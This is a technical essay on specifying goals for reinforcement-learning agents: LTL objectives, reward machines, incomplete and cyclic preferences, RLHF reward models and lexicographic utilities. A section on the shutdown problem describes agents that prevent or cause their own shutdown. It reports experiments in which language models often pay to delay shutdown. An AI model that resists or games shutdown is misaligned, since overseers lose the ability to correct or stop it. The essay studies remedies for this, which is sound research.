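Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes goals for whole trajectories. Its formulas combine statements about the current state, such as "the robot is at the dock", using "and", "or", "not" and time operators, mainly X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). A formula is either true or false of an infinite trajectory, and the value of a policy is the probability that the formula is true of the trajectory it produces.

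Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, express the pole-balancing task as G up, which means that the pole always stays up. Another formula, G F dock, means that at every step the robot will visit the dock then or later, so it visits infinitely often. In the original robot example, Stay and Shuttle satisfy this formula and Settle does not.

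One can translate each formula into an automaton, which has a finite set of memory states and a rule that determines which infinite sequences of those states it accepts. The automaton for G up has two states, "never fallen" and "has fallen", and can never leave "has fallen" once it enters it. It accepts a trajectory if it never enters "has fallen". The automaton for G F dock records whether the robot is at the dock, and accepts a trajectory if the robot is there infinitely often.

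Alur and colleagues describe the usual way to turn such a goal into a reward. The designer combines the automaton with the environment, attaches rewards to the combined transitions and runs a standard learning algorithm. The difficulty comes from replacing the rule for accepting infinite sequences with a discounted sum, rather than from memory, since both automata here need only two states.

Suppose the goal is G dock (always be at the dock) and the robot leaves the dock with probability ε at each step. If ε is 0, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1. If ε is positive, the robot will eventually leave, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. Under this goal, ε = 0 therefore ranks above every positive value, and all positive values rank equally.

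No discounted reward machine can produce this ranking. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that small changes to a policy change its value under a reward machine only slightly, so if every positive ε gave the same value, ε = 0 would have to give that value too. The same example works for G F dock if the robot can never return from the garden.

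### Keeping the best policy

A designer may need only the optimal policy. In the last example, a reward of 1 for each step at the dock makes it optimal never to leave. But a reward that works for one set of transition probabilities may fail for another.

Suppose a pump has to run forever, and its operator can choose between two settings. The first has a 0.1% chance of breaking the pump at every step. The second has a 10% chance of breaking it on the first step, and none afterwards. The chance of running forever is 0 with the first setting and 90% with the second. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for each step the pump survives, the first setting is worth 90.9 and the second 90.

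Raising γ to 0.999 makes the second setting better, with a value of 900 compared with about 500 for the first. But if the first setting breaks the pump only 0.01% of the time, its value rises to about 909 and it is better again. Someone who does not know the probabilities cannot choose a γ that is certain to be high enough.

Alur and colleagues prove that no translation into discounted reward machines preserves optimality for all LTL formulas if it must leave the environment unchanged and cannot depend on the transition probabilities. Even if a translation may change the environment, as adding memory does, it cannot guarantee for "always" and "eventually" goals that a nearly optimal policy for the discounted reward is nearly optimal for the original goal.

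Long-run average reward avoids the problem with the pump, because a failure counts in full no matter how late it happens. The average is 0 for the first setting and 0.9 for the second. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates LTL goals, and a broader class of goals that automata can define, into average rewards. The translation preserves optimality and doesn't use the transition probabilities.

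### When an agent can learn such goals from samples

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn from experience. A common standard, PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct"), requires the agent to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples. The limit may depend on the size of the environment, the goal, and the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the unknown probabilities.

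Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal meets this standard if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the goal has succeeded. "The light is on for the first two steps" therefore meets it, but goals that require something to hold "always" or happen "eventually" generally do not.

The example has a starting state g and two permanent states, h and q. In one environment, action a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The goal is to reach h eventually, which is certain if the agent keeps taking the right action and impossible if it keeps taking the wrong one. Until the agent leaves g, it can only guess which environment it is in. If p is one in a million, 1,000 samples have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing which environment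 it is in. For any number of samples, a small enough p makes them almost useless.

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has to reach h within ten steps, even the right action succeeds only about once in 100,000 attempts, so a wrong guess barely lowers its chance of success. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes rewards in the distant future negligible. This helps an agent learn, but it also prevents a discounted reward from reproducing the ranking of policies under G dock.

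Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for "always" and "eventually" goals, a result that Yang and colleagues describe as a weaker version of their own theorem. Both results concern guarantees that must hold in every possible environment. An agent that knew p was at least 1% could work out how many samples it needed, and Yang and colleagues list earlier methods that get guarantees by making extra assumptions of this kind. Their theorem also does not rule out methods that find the best policy only in the limit.

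### Carrying the total so far

Some goals concern the total reward but are not simply to maximise it. For example, a robot might have to collect exactly three apples. The memory added to the state is then the total so far, which Ávila Pires and colleagues call the stock in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this technique in 2011 for a risk-averse objective, and Ávila Pires and colleagues extend it to a wide range of others.

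Without discounting, each reward is simply added to the stock. With discounting, the update is

new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ.

Dividing by γ puts past rewards on the same scale as future ones. After t steps, the starting stock plus the whole return equals γᵗ times the sum of the current stock and the return still to come. An agent that knows its stock can therefore aim for a particular total without remembering how it earned the rewards so far.

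Suppose a plant needs 3 or 4 litres of water, and the robot has two rounds in which to water it. In each round the robot can do nothing, pour in a 1-litre cup of water, or use a hose that delivers 1 or 3 litres with equal probability. A total of 3 or 4 litres has utility 1, and any other total has utility 0.

Dynamic programming starts with the last round and works backwards.

| Stock before the last round | Best action | Chance of success |
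|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hose | ½ |
| 1 | Hose | ½ |
| 2 | Cup | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | Nothing | 1 |
| 5 or more | Any | 0 |

In the first round, using the hose leaves a stock of 1 or 3 litres, so the chance of success is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. Pouring a cup or doing nothing gives a chance of ½. The best policy is to use the hose, stop if it delivered 3 litres, and use it again if it delivered 1. A robot that knew the round but not the stock would have at most a ½ chance of success.

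An ordinary reward can express this goal once the state includes the stock, and the state doesn't need the full history. The reward is again the telescoping one, which equals the change in utility at each step: 1 for going from 0 to 3 litres, 0 for going from 0 to 1, and −1 for going from 3 to 6. Six groups of totals are enough to compute it, namely 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more. If the robot could also drain the pot by any amount, the totals above 5 would need separate groups, and a finite memory would not be enough.

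Changing the starting stock changes the target. An apple-picking agent that tries to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible collects three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this method to train a single agent to reach various requested scores in the video game Pong.

Their version of dynamic programming tracks the whole distribution of returns. It requires two conditions. First, an option that is at least as good as another from every starting point must remain so when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying all totals by γ must not reverse a preference. For endless tasks, they also assume that small changes in the distribution of returns cause only proportionately small changes in the objective.

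| Objective | Fixed length, no discounting | Fixed length, discounting | Endless, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best average over a worst-case share of outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest expected squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Highest chance of exceeding a target | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
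| Total within a range | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

In undiscounted tasks of fixed length, the method can optimise any expected utility of the total, whereas dynamic programming without the stock can optimise only linear and exponential utilities. The objective of keeping the total within a range fails the second condition because multiplying by γ can move a total into or out of the range.

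Maximising the chance of exceeding a target can fail in endless tasks. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait, and it wants to maximise the chance that its total reward exceeds 0. Waiting one more step and then taking the reward is always as good as taking it now. The method can therefore make the agent wait at every step and never take the reward.

### What the memory costs

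The combined problem can have as many states as the number of environment states multiplied by the number of memory values. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) gives the same product as the upper limit on how many classes of history a controller with finite memory can distinguish. Rewarding several goals at once can require many more states. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) builds one automaton for each rewarded formula, so eight formulas with three automaton states each can multiply the number of states by 6,561.

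The agent does not have to learn how the memory works, because the designer already knows its rules. Alur and colleagues point out that one can simulate the combined environment without knowing any transition probabilities, by taking a step in the original environment and then updating the memory.

Whoever calculates the reward needs the memory, but the agent also needs it to act well. Suppose the robot's owner tracks the coffee and sends the reward, while the robot knows only its location. If the robot always turns the same way in the corridor, it never delivers the coffee. Its best policy is to toss a coin there, which gives an expected return of 2/49, about a third of the 1/8 it could get with the memory. An objective goal, in the sense of Bowling and colleagues, can therefore have a Markov reward that the agent cannot pursue well without a memory of its own.

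Whether the enlarged problem still describes the same agent depends on what the agent could already remember. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) notes that a policy based only on the enlarged state can be read as a history-dependent policy in the original environment. If the agent already remembers its history, the extra state gives it no new information, so its behaviour and preferences stay the same. But the absent-minded driver cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit, so recording this in the state would remove the problem he faces.

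The enlarged problem also has more policies to rank. In the bell task, the robot had four deterministic policies when it could consider only its location. If it also knows whether it rang on the previous step, it has sixteen, even without counting its first choice. Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms using only policies that depend on the environment's current state. Under this restriction, a reward machine can base the robot's reward on whether it fetched the coffee before returning to the office, but the robot cannot use the machine's memory to decide which way to turn.

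## Preferences with gaps or cycles

State augmentation helps an agent whose preferences depend on the past, as long as the agent can compare every pair of histories. But some agents leave certain options unranked, and others have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Why a gap is not indifference

*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and a co-author, gives the example of two friends who have to share a pizza. They swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one.

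| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. This lack of preference differs from indifference, which would make anchovy exactly as good as both, so pepperoni could not be better than mushroom. A single utility function can't represent these preferences either, since it would have to give anchovy the same number as both pepperoni and mushroom while giving pepperoni a higher number than mushroom.

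If two options are tied, making one slightly better settles the choice. Upgrading mushroom to pepperoni is an improvement, but the pair still can't choose between pepperoni and anchovy, so mushroom and anchovy were not tied. Two utility functions can represent this if one option counts as better only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

### Utility theory without completeness

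The same rule works for lotteries. Suppose John and David can exchange an anchovy pizza for a gamble that gives sausage with probability p and cheese otherwise. The gamble is worth 4p to each of them, while anchovy is worth 3 to David and 1 to John. They agree to gamble if p is at least ¾ and to keep the anchovy if p is at most ¼. Between these values, they have no preference as a pair. An agent with complete preferences would switch at a single value of p.

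Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop the idea. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) develops it. The paper keeps transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, and assumes that the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set does. Preferences then satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that A ≽ B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, which gives the vNM theorem.

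More than one set of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Suppose a third friend joins whose utility for each pizza is the sum of David's and John's. He agrees whenever the other two agree, so adding his utility function to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents. The 2002 draft of the paper shows that this is essentially the only way such sets can differ. Two sets represent the same preferences when they generate the same functions by adding, scaling up or down, shifting by a constant and taking limits.

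Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had looked for one utility function that agrees with every preference the agent does have. For example, the third friend's utility gives pepperoni 5, anchovy 4 and mushroom 3, so it respects the preference for pepperoni over mushroom. One of Aumann's theorems was false as stated, and his 1964 correction gives conditions under which it holds, such as a stronger form of continuity.

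A function of this kind loses information, because it also ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. A reader can't tell from the numbers 5, 4 and 3 alone which of these preferences the pair really has. The same applies to rewards. If a finite set of utilities represents an agent, and each breaks up into Markov rewards with the same discounts, a designer can add the rewards. The agent won't prefer any other policy to one that is optimal for the sum. But the sum also ranks policies that the agent leaves unranked, and it may exclude some that the agent would accept. In the pizza example, adding the two utilities excludes anchovy, which beats pepperoni only if David's utility counts more than twice as much as John's.

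### Reading an agent as a committee

In an earlier essay, Wentworth used committees to explain why some agents' choices depend on what they already have. An agent might refuse to trade a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and also refuse the reverse trade, whereas an indifferent agent would make either trade without being paid. The agent that refuses has no utility function over toppings, yet no series of trades can return it to a topping it gave up, because it trades only for something it prefers and its preferences contain no cycles.

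Wentworth argued that, for any finite set of options, a committee of utility maximisers with vetoes can reproduce such preferences. Each member's utility is one dimension, and an option is better than another if it is at least as high in every dimension and higher in at least one. John and David need two dimensions, and more complicated patterns of gaps may need more. He suggested that this describes financial markets, where the traders are the members and past trades determine each trader's wealth. It might also describe people, who often seem to have several competing sets of wants.

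Including an agent's history in the state can create gaps in its preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Splitting New York into two states, one for each route, removes the contradiction. But she can never move directly from one version of New York to the other, so her choices reveal no preference between them.

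Wentworth's argument covers only choices whose outcomes are certain. Dubra and colleagues' theorem covers lotteries, but it assumes independence and continuity, whereas Wentworth started from the weaker assumption that the agent doesn't waste resources.

### Whether the committee should become one agent

A colleague later persuaded Wentworth that committees do waste something, and *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument. If John and David have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Both would gain if John allowed the first swap and David the second, because together the swaps would replace some mushroom with pepperoni.

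Suppose they have mushroom a quarter of the time and are then offered anchovy, and otherwise have anchovy and are offered pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give way | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives way, and David does with probability ⅓ | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

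If both simply give way, David loses. Randomising his concession instead keeps the chance of anchovy at 75% and moves the other 25% from mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain. They could sign a contract in advance that binds them to the result of a single random draw. After the draw, they either have a complete ranking of the three pizzas or lack only a preference between anchovy and pepperoni, which they can treat as a tie.

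The essay generalises this to any case in which one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. If there is no such triple, every gap can count as a tie and a utility function exists. An agent that can bind itself should therefore keep filling its gaps until it becomes a utility maximiser.

This conclusion depends on several premises, most of which the essay acknowledges. The members must ignore future offers when they vote on a swap but consider them when they sign the contract. They must also agree on how likely each offer is, and the swaps must be possible. If a swap required a member's death, no later swap could bring him back, and he would be unlikely to agree to make that swap first.

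The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, and that an agent can keep its gaps and follow a better rule. Under his Caprice Rule, an agent that foresees both offers swaps mushroom for anchovy to reach pepperoni. It also never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down, so nobody can lead it from pepperoni to anchovy and then to mushroom. An agent that can't foresee the second offer may end up with mushroom, but it won't know that it could have had pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

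A designer or a training process might foresee what the agent does not. Thornley answers that completing the agent's preferences reduces the risk of a needlessly bad outcome only if some sequences of offers are more likely than others. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, an improved version of A is available only to agents that first choose B. In the other, an improved version of B is available only to agents that first choose A. Half the time, an agent that cannot tell which case it is in will miss an improved version of what it chose, whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin.

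The argument for completing preferences works best for an agent that plans its commitments carefully and then trades without looking ahead. Thornley's reply requires an agent that always looks ahead and remembers what it has turned down. Even for that agent, each refusal restricts later choices, so over a long series of offers it may become hard to distinguish from an agent that completed its preferences at the start.

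### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley defends gaps because he wants to use one to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design a capable agent that does not resist being turned off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under conditions that include transitivity, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will cause the press if it prefers what would happen with the button pressed. An agent with no preference between the two outcomes has no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

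*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many trajectories that end in shutdown after the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because a good long trajectory is better than a bad long one, but a short trajectory is unranked against both, just as anchovy is unranked against pepperoni and mushroom.

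Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A POST agent would choose at random between a long life and a short one. This may be less alarming than it seems, because a deployed agent rarely chooses its lifespan directly, and more often chooses between lotteries that give some chance to each length. Thornley and colleagues argue that a POST agent won't give up anything to shift those chances. Doing so would be like tossing a coin to decide between two options and then paying someone to bias the coin. This step from trajectories to lotteries requires a further assumption about competent agents, and they describe the argument as somewhat speculative.

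Even an agent that never incurs a cost in this sense may make its shutdown depend on events. Suppose it receives good news with probability 90% and bad news otherwise, and can then shut itself down or carry on. It prefers carrying on after good news to carrying on after bad news. If it ignores the news and shuts down half the time, it carries on after bad news 5% of the time. It could instead always shut down after bad news, and shut down 4/9 of the time after good news. The overall chance of shutdown is still ½, but it now carries on only after good news. Its prospects improve if it survives and are no worse if it doesn't, so it prefers this plan. Thornley acknowledges such cases as a limitation.

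### Training gaps with an ordinary reward

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same small environment many times in a row, and the reward depends on which lengths it chose in earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of the chosen length. Repeating a length reduces the reward, and choosing a neglected one raises it.

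With two rounds, two lengths and λ = 0.9, the best trajectory of either length earns 1 in the first round. In the second round, it earns 0.949 if the agent repeats its earlier length and 1.054 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.949 in total, while one that tosses a fair coin each round earns 2.001 in expectation. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with two or more rounds, every optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible given the length.

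An agent that remembered the first round would do even better by always switching, for a total of 2.054. The designers therefore make the rounds look identical and give the agent no record of earlier ones. The method depends on leaving this record out, because adding it through state augmentation would make the reward Markov, and tossing a coin would no longer be optimal. The learning algorithm maximises an ordinary expected sum of rewards over the whole series, but it produces an agent whose choices within a round fit no utility function over trajectories.

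In the main experiment, the agents collected coins in a grid that shut down after four steps, or after eight if they pressed a button. Thornley and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of the chosen length, which is 1 when both lengths are equally likely and 0 when the agent always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given its chosen length. Agents trained with DReST had an average neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90. Those trained with a conventional reward scored 0.94 for usefulness but 0.20 for neutrality, because they nearly always pressed the button.

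### Larger agents and the cost of neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended DReST training to neural networks and language models. On new grids, networks trained with DReST had a neutrality of about 0.75 and collected 11% or 17% more of the available coins than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers suspect that acting at random helps prevent overfitting.

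The order of the options had influenced some of the language-model results, so those experiments were repeated with larger models and random orderings. The paper's October 2026 version reports a neutrality of 0.65 to 0.88 for four models trained with DReST, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for conventional training. All four DReST-trained models almost always chose the better piece of work for a given shutdown time.

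A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they are shut down. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. It can change the chances to 25% and 75%, but its work will then score only 1 or 7. This trade raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown is early or late, so a score maximiser should make it and a neutral agent should not. The models had not been trained on lotteries of this kind. The table gives the share of answers in which the model made the trade, including a follow-up test where doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6.

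| Model | Main test, conventional | Main test, DReST | Small gain, conventional | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

In every case, DReST reduced how often the models paid for a later shutdown, but on the main test all four still paid about two thirds of the time or more. Outside the main test, two shares fell below 50%. Randomness alone cannot explain this, because more random answers would push the shares towards 50%. The models have partly learned not to pay for a later shutdown, but they are still far from neutral.

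Thorstad objects to the goal itself. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short trajectory or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent that can choose freely takes each option half the time, so it collects 50.5 coins on average, and the loss grows without limit as the longer trajectory becomes more valuable. The measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others whose trajectories are equally long. Cullen and colleagues recognise that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and plan to test whether neutral agents are useful in that sense. Thorstad also doubts that gaps in preferences are necessary. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent could prefer to carry on and still stop on request, if it cared enough about the request.

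### Why no reward fits a cycle

Preferences with gaps are too few to define a utility function, and cyclic preferences contradict one another. Combining the rankings of people who are each consistent can produce either problem. Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If a group preference requires unanimity, the group has no preference between any two answers. If it requires only a majority, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

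This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers. The usual method fits one reward r to everyone's comparisons together, and predicts that people choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). To predict ⅔, the reward for A must be higher than the reward for B by log 2, or about 0.69. The same must hold for B over C and for C over A. Going round the loop, the differences have to add up to

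(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0,

but the votes require 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with these probabilities to introduce their analysis. The best the reward can do is to treat all three answers as equal and predict ½ every time.

A reward model doesn't work with the answers directly. It first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and answers with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of a perfect predictor of the votes, is exactly the sum of two parts:

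- The embedding loss is the error from treating different answers as the same.
- The agreement cost is the error from fitting a single reward to the preferences that remain visible.

Suppose an embedding cannot distinguish A from C. B beats C two thirds of the time and loses to A two thirds of the time, so it appears evenly matched with the merged answer. The cycle disappears, and a constant reward fits the remaining preferences perfectly. The error is 0.057 per comparison of two different answers, measured with natural logarithms, and all of it is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three answers, the embedding loss is 0 and the agreement cost is 0.057, which no choice of scores for the embedded answers can remove.

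Dong and colleagues also prove that the agreement cost has a lower bound that grows with the square of the sum around each loop. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and simulated preferences, adding dimensions to the embedding reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that the richest embedding can be a poor choice.

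That conclusion needs qualifying. If each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller one, it can reproduce any reward the smaller one allows. The lowest achievable total error therefore can't increase, and the agreement cost of the best reward can rise by no more than the embedding loss falls. A higher total must come from how the reward was fitted, restricted or estimated. The error still divides into two parts, which show how much of it a designer could remove with a better embedding and how much would require something other than a single reward.

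### Putting the menu or the past into the state

One can always remove a cycle by describing the options in more detail. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. If "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was cocoa" count as different outcomes, a reward of 1 for each chosen outcome and 0 for each rejected one fits all three choices. This gives up what Thorstad calls menu-independence, the condition that a preference between two options is the same whatever else is available. Without it, the reward cannot predict what the person will choose when offered all three drinks and, like the indicator reward, only records what they chose before.

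Adding the history has a similar effect. A reward of 1 for each trade fits anyone who keeps paying to trade around a cycle. It may be the right description of someone who enjoys trading, but it fits a confused person equally well, so under this reward we can no longer call the payments a mistake.

A reward can also represent an agent with preference gaps if the state includes what the agent currently has. When John and David are offered swaps among pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy, their choices maximise a reward of 1 for swapping mushroom for pepperoni, −1 for any other swap and 0 for keeping what they have. This reward reproduces their behaviour for every sequence of offers. But the total reward is 1 if they start with mushroom and swap it for pepperoni, and 0 if they have pepperoni all along, although both would rather have pepperoni from the start.

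## Strict priorities, constraints and attitudes to risk

An agent can rank every pair of options without cycles and still violate continuity or independence. For example, it may put one concern strictly before another, keep some average within a limit, or dislike variation in its total reward.

### Utility as a list of numbers

Suppose a delivery robot works near a road. Its owner always prefers the option with the lower chance of injuring someone, and considers the number of deliveries only when those chances are equal. These preferences violate continuity. Ten safe deliveries are better than four, and four are better than an injury. A mixture of ten deliveries and an injury is worse than four safe deliveries if it carries any chance of injury, however small, and better if it carries none, so no mixture is exactly as good as four safe deliveries.

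Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three vNM axioms still maximise an expected utility, but each outcome's utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares the expected first entries, and looks at the second entries only if the first are equal. Mathematicians call this lexicographic comparison, because dictionaries order words the same way. For the robot's owner, an injury has utility (−1, 0) and d safe deliveries have utility (0, d). Fishburn (1971) gave a more direct proof, in which each level of priority corresponds to a class of gaps between options.

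The lists are less unique than ordinary utilities, because one can add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one without changing any preference. For example, the owner could subtract 1,000 deliveries from the second entry for every injury, since the second entries matter only when the chances of injury are equal.

With infinitely many outcomes, the list may need infinitely many entries. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* works with finite lists and gives a condition, Safety First, under which two entries are enough. Any lottery with some chance of the unsafe outcome must be worse than every safe lottery, and preferences among safe lotteries must satisfy continuity. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a similar result directly from the vNM theorem and uses Aumann's work to extend it to incomplete preferences.

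The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* suggests keeping utility a single number by reading it as covering only the strongest preferences at stake. If two options have equal utility, the agent may still prefer one, but not enough to give up any chance of something more important.

### Strict priorities over time

For an agent that acts over time, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds memorylessness, in a version that also allows transitions after which nothing matters. The utility of a transition t followed by a lottery L is then

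u(t·L) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(L).

This is the recursion for scalar rewards, except that u and r are lists and a matrix Γ(t) replaces the multiplier. The matrix has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, so future higher-priority entries can affect lower-priority entries of the total, but not the reverse. If t ends the task, the matrix is instead zero. If the preferences satisfy temporal γ-indifference with the same γ for every transition, each entry of the total is an ordinary discounted sum.

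With a single unsafe outcome, the recursion for a transition that neither causes the harm nor ends the task is

u₁(t·L) = u₁(L),

u₂(t·L) = (1 + u₁(L))r(t) + γ(t)u₂(L).

Here 1 + u₁(L) is the probability that the future is safe. Suppose the robot delivers a parcel worth 5. It then has a 10% chance of injuring someone, and otherwise delivers a parcel worth 4. With a discount of ½, the future has utility (−0.1, 3.6), and the whole plan has utility (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + ½ × 3.6) = (−0.1, 6.3). The robot is certain to deliver the first parcel, but that parcel adds only 4.5 because the owner regards all histories with an injury as equally bad, whatever the robot delivered beforehand.

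*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that every finite MDP with such rewards has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state, provided that every number on the matrices' diagonals is below 1. The proof constructs such a policy by solving the MDP for the first entry, deleting every action that is not optimal for it, solving what is left for the second entry, and so on.

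The condition on the diagonals excludes the safety recursion above, which doesn't discount the first entry. The method still works there, because a robot keeps its chance of injury at the minimum if it avoids every action that would raise that minimum. But the method can fail if the first priority is to achieve something. Suppose the robot must above all return home eventually, and it earns 1 for each step it spends in the garden. It can always stay one more step and still return later, so each extra step is an improvement. But if it stays forever, it never returns, so no policy is optimal. Discounting the first entry would solve this but change the goal, since even a brief delay in getting home would then outweigh any reward in the garden.

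### What a large penalty can copy

Designers often use a single reward instead, with a large penalty for the harm. The table gives three plans for the delivery robot, with a penalty of 1,000 for an injury.

| Plan | Chance of injury | Deliveries | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the road | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cross with the parcels | 1% | 10 | 0 |
| Cross without the parcels | 1% | 0 | −10 |

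Any penalty above 600, including this one, ranks these plans as the owner does. Every finite environment has a large enough penalty, because it has finitely many deterministic policies and therefore a smallest non-zero difference between their chances of harm. The penalty must exceed the range of the other rewards divided by this difference. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that a scalar reward may be enough for a specific task in a known environment.

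The penalty does not reproduce the owner's ranking of randomised policies, even in this environment. Suppose the robot goes round the road 1% of the time and otherwise crosses without the parcels. The chance of injury is then 0.99%, so the owner prefers this policy to crossing with the parcels. But the policy scores −9.86, while crossing with the parcels scores 0. A larger penalty would correct this comparison, but the error would return if the robot went round less often.

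The penalty may also lead the robot to choose the wrong plan in another environment. If traffic thins and the chance of injury falls to 0.1%, crossing with the parcels scores 9, so the robot crosses. With a penalty of W, it crosses whenever the chance is below 6/W. A designer who doesn't know how small the chances may be cannot choose a W that is certain to be large enough, just as the operator of the pump could not choose a safe γ.

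It is less clear that the owner should want a strict priority. If every trip carries a slightly higher risk than standing still, the robot will never leave the depot. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* limits such objectives to cases where the concerns cannot be traded off, and acknowledges that these may be uncommon. It also mentions an algorithm by Wray and colleagues that allows each objective some slack. Slack lets the robot leave the depot but can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the owner accepts more risk for more deliveries, as long as the risk rises by at most one percentage point. She then prefers two deliveries at a risk of 0.8% to one at no risk, and three at 1.6% to two at 0.8%, but one at no risk to three at 1.6%.

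### Goals with a limit on an average

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward function while keeping the expected totals of the others within set limits. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity, using an example in which the agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time.

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
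| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at or above 0. Any lottery that meets this constraint is better than any that does not.

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, which has an expected main reward of ½ and an expected second reward of 0. A is better than LL, which breaks the limit. Independence requires A to remain better when each option is mixed equally with RR. Mixing RR with A gives an expected main reward of ¼ and an expected second reward of ½, while mixing it with LL gives ½ and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with LL is better because its main reward is higher, which violates independence.

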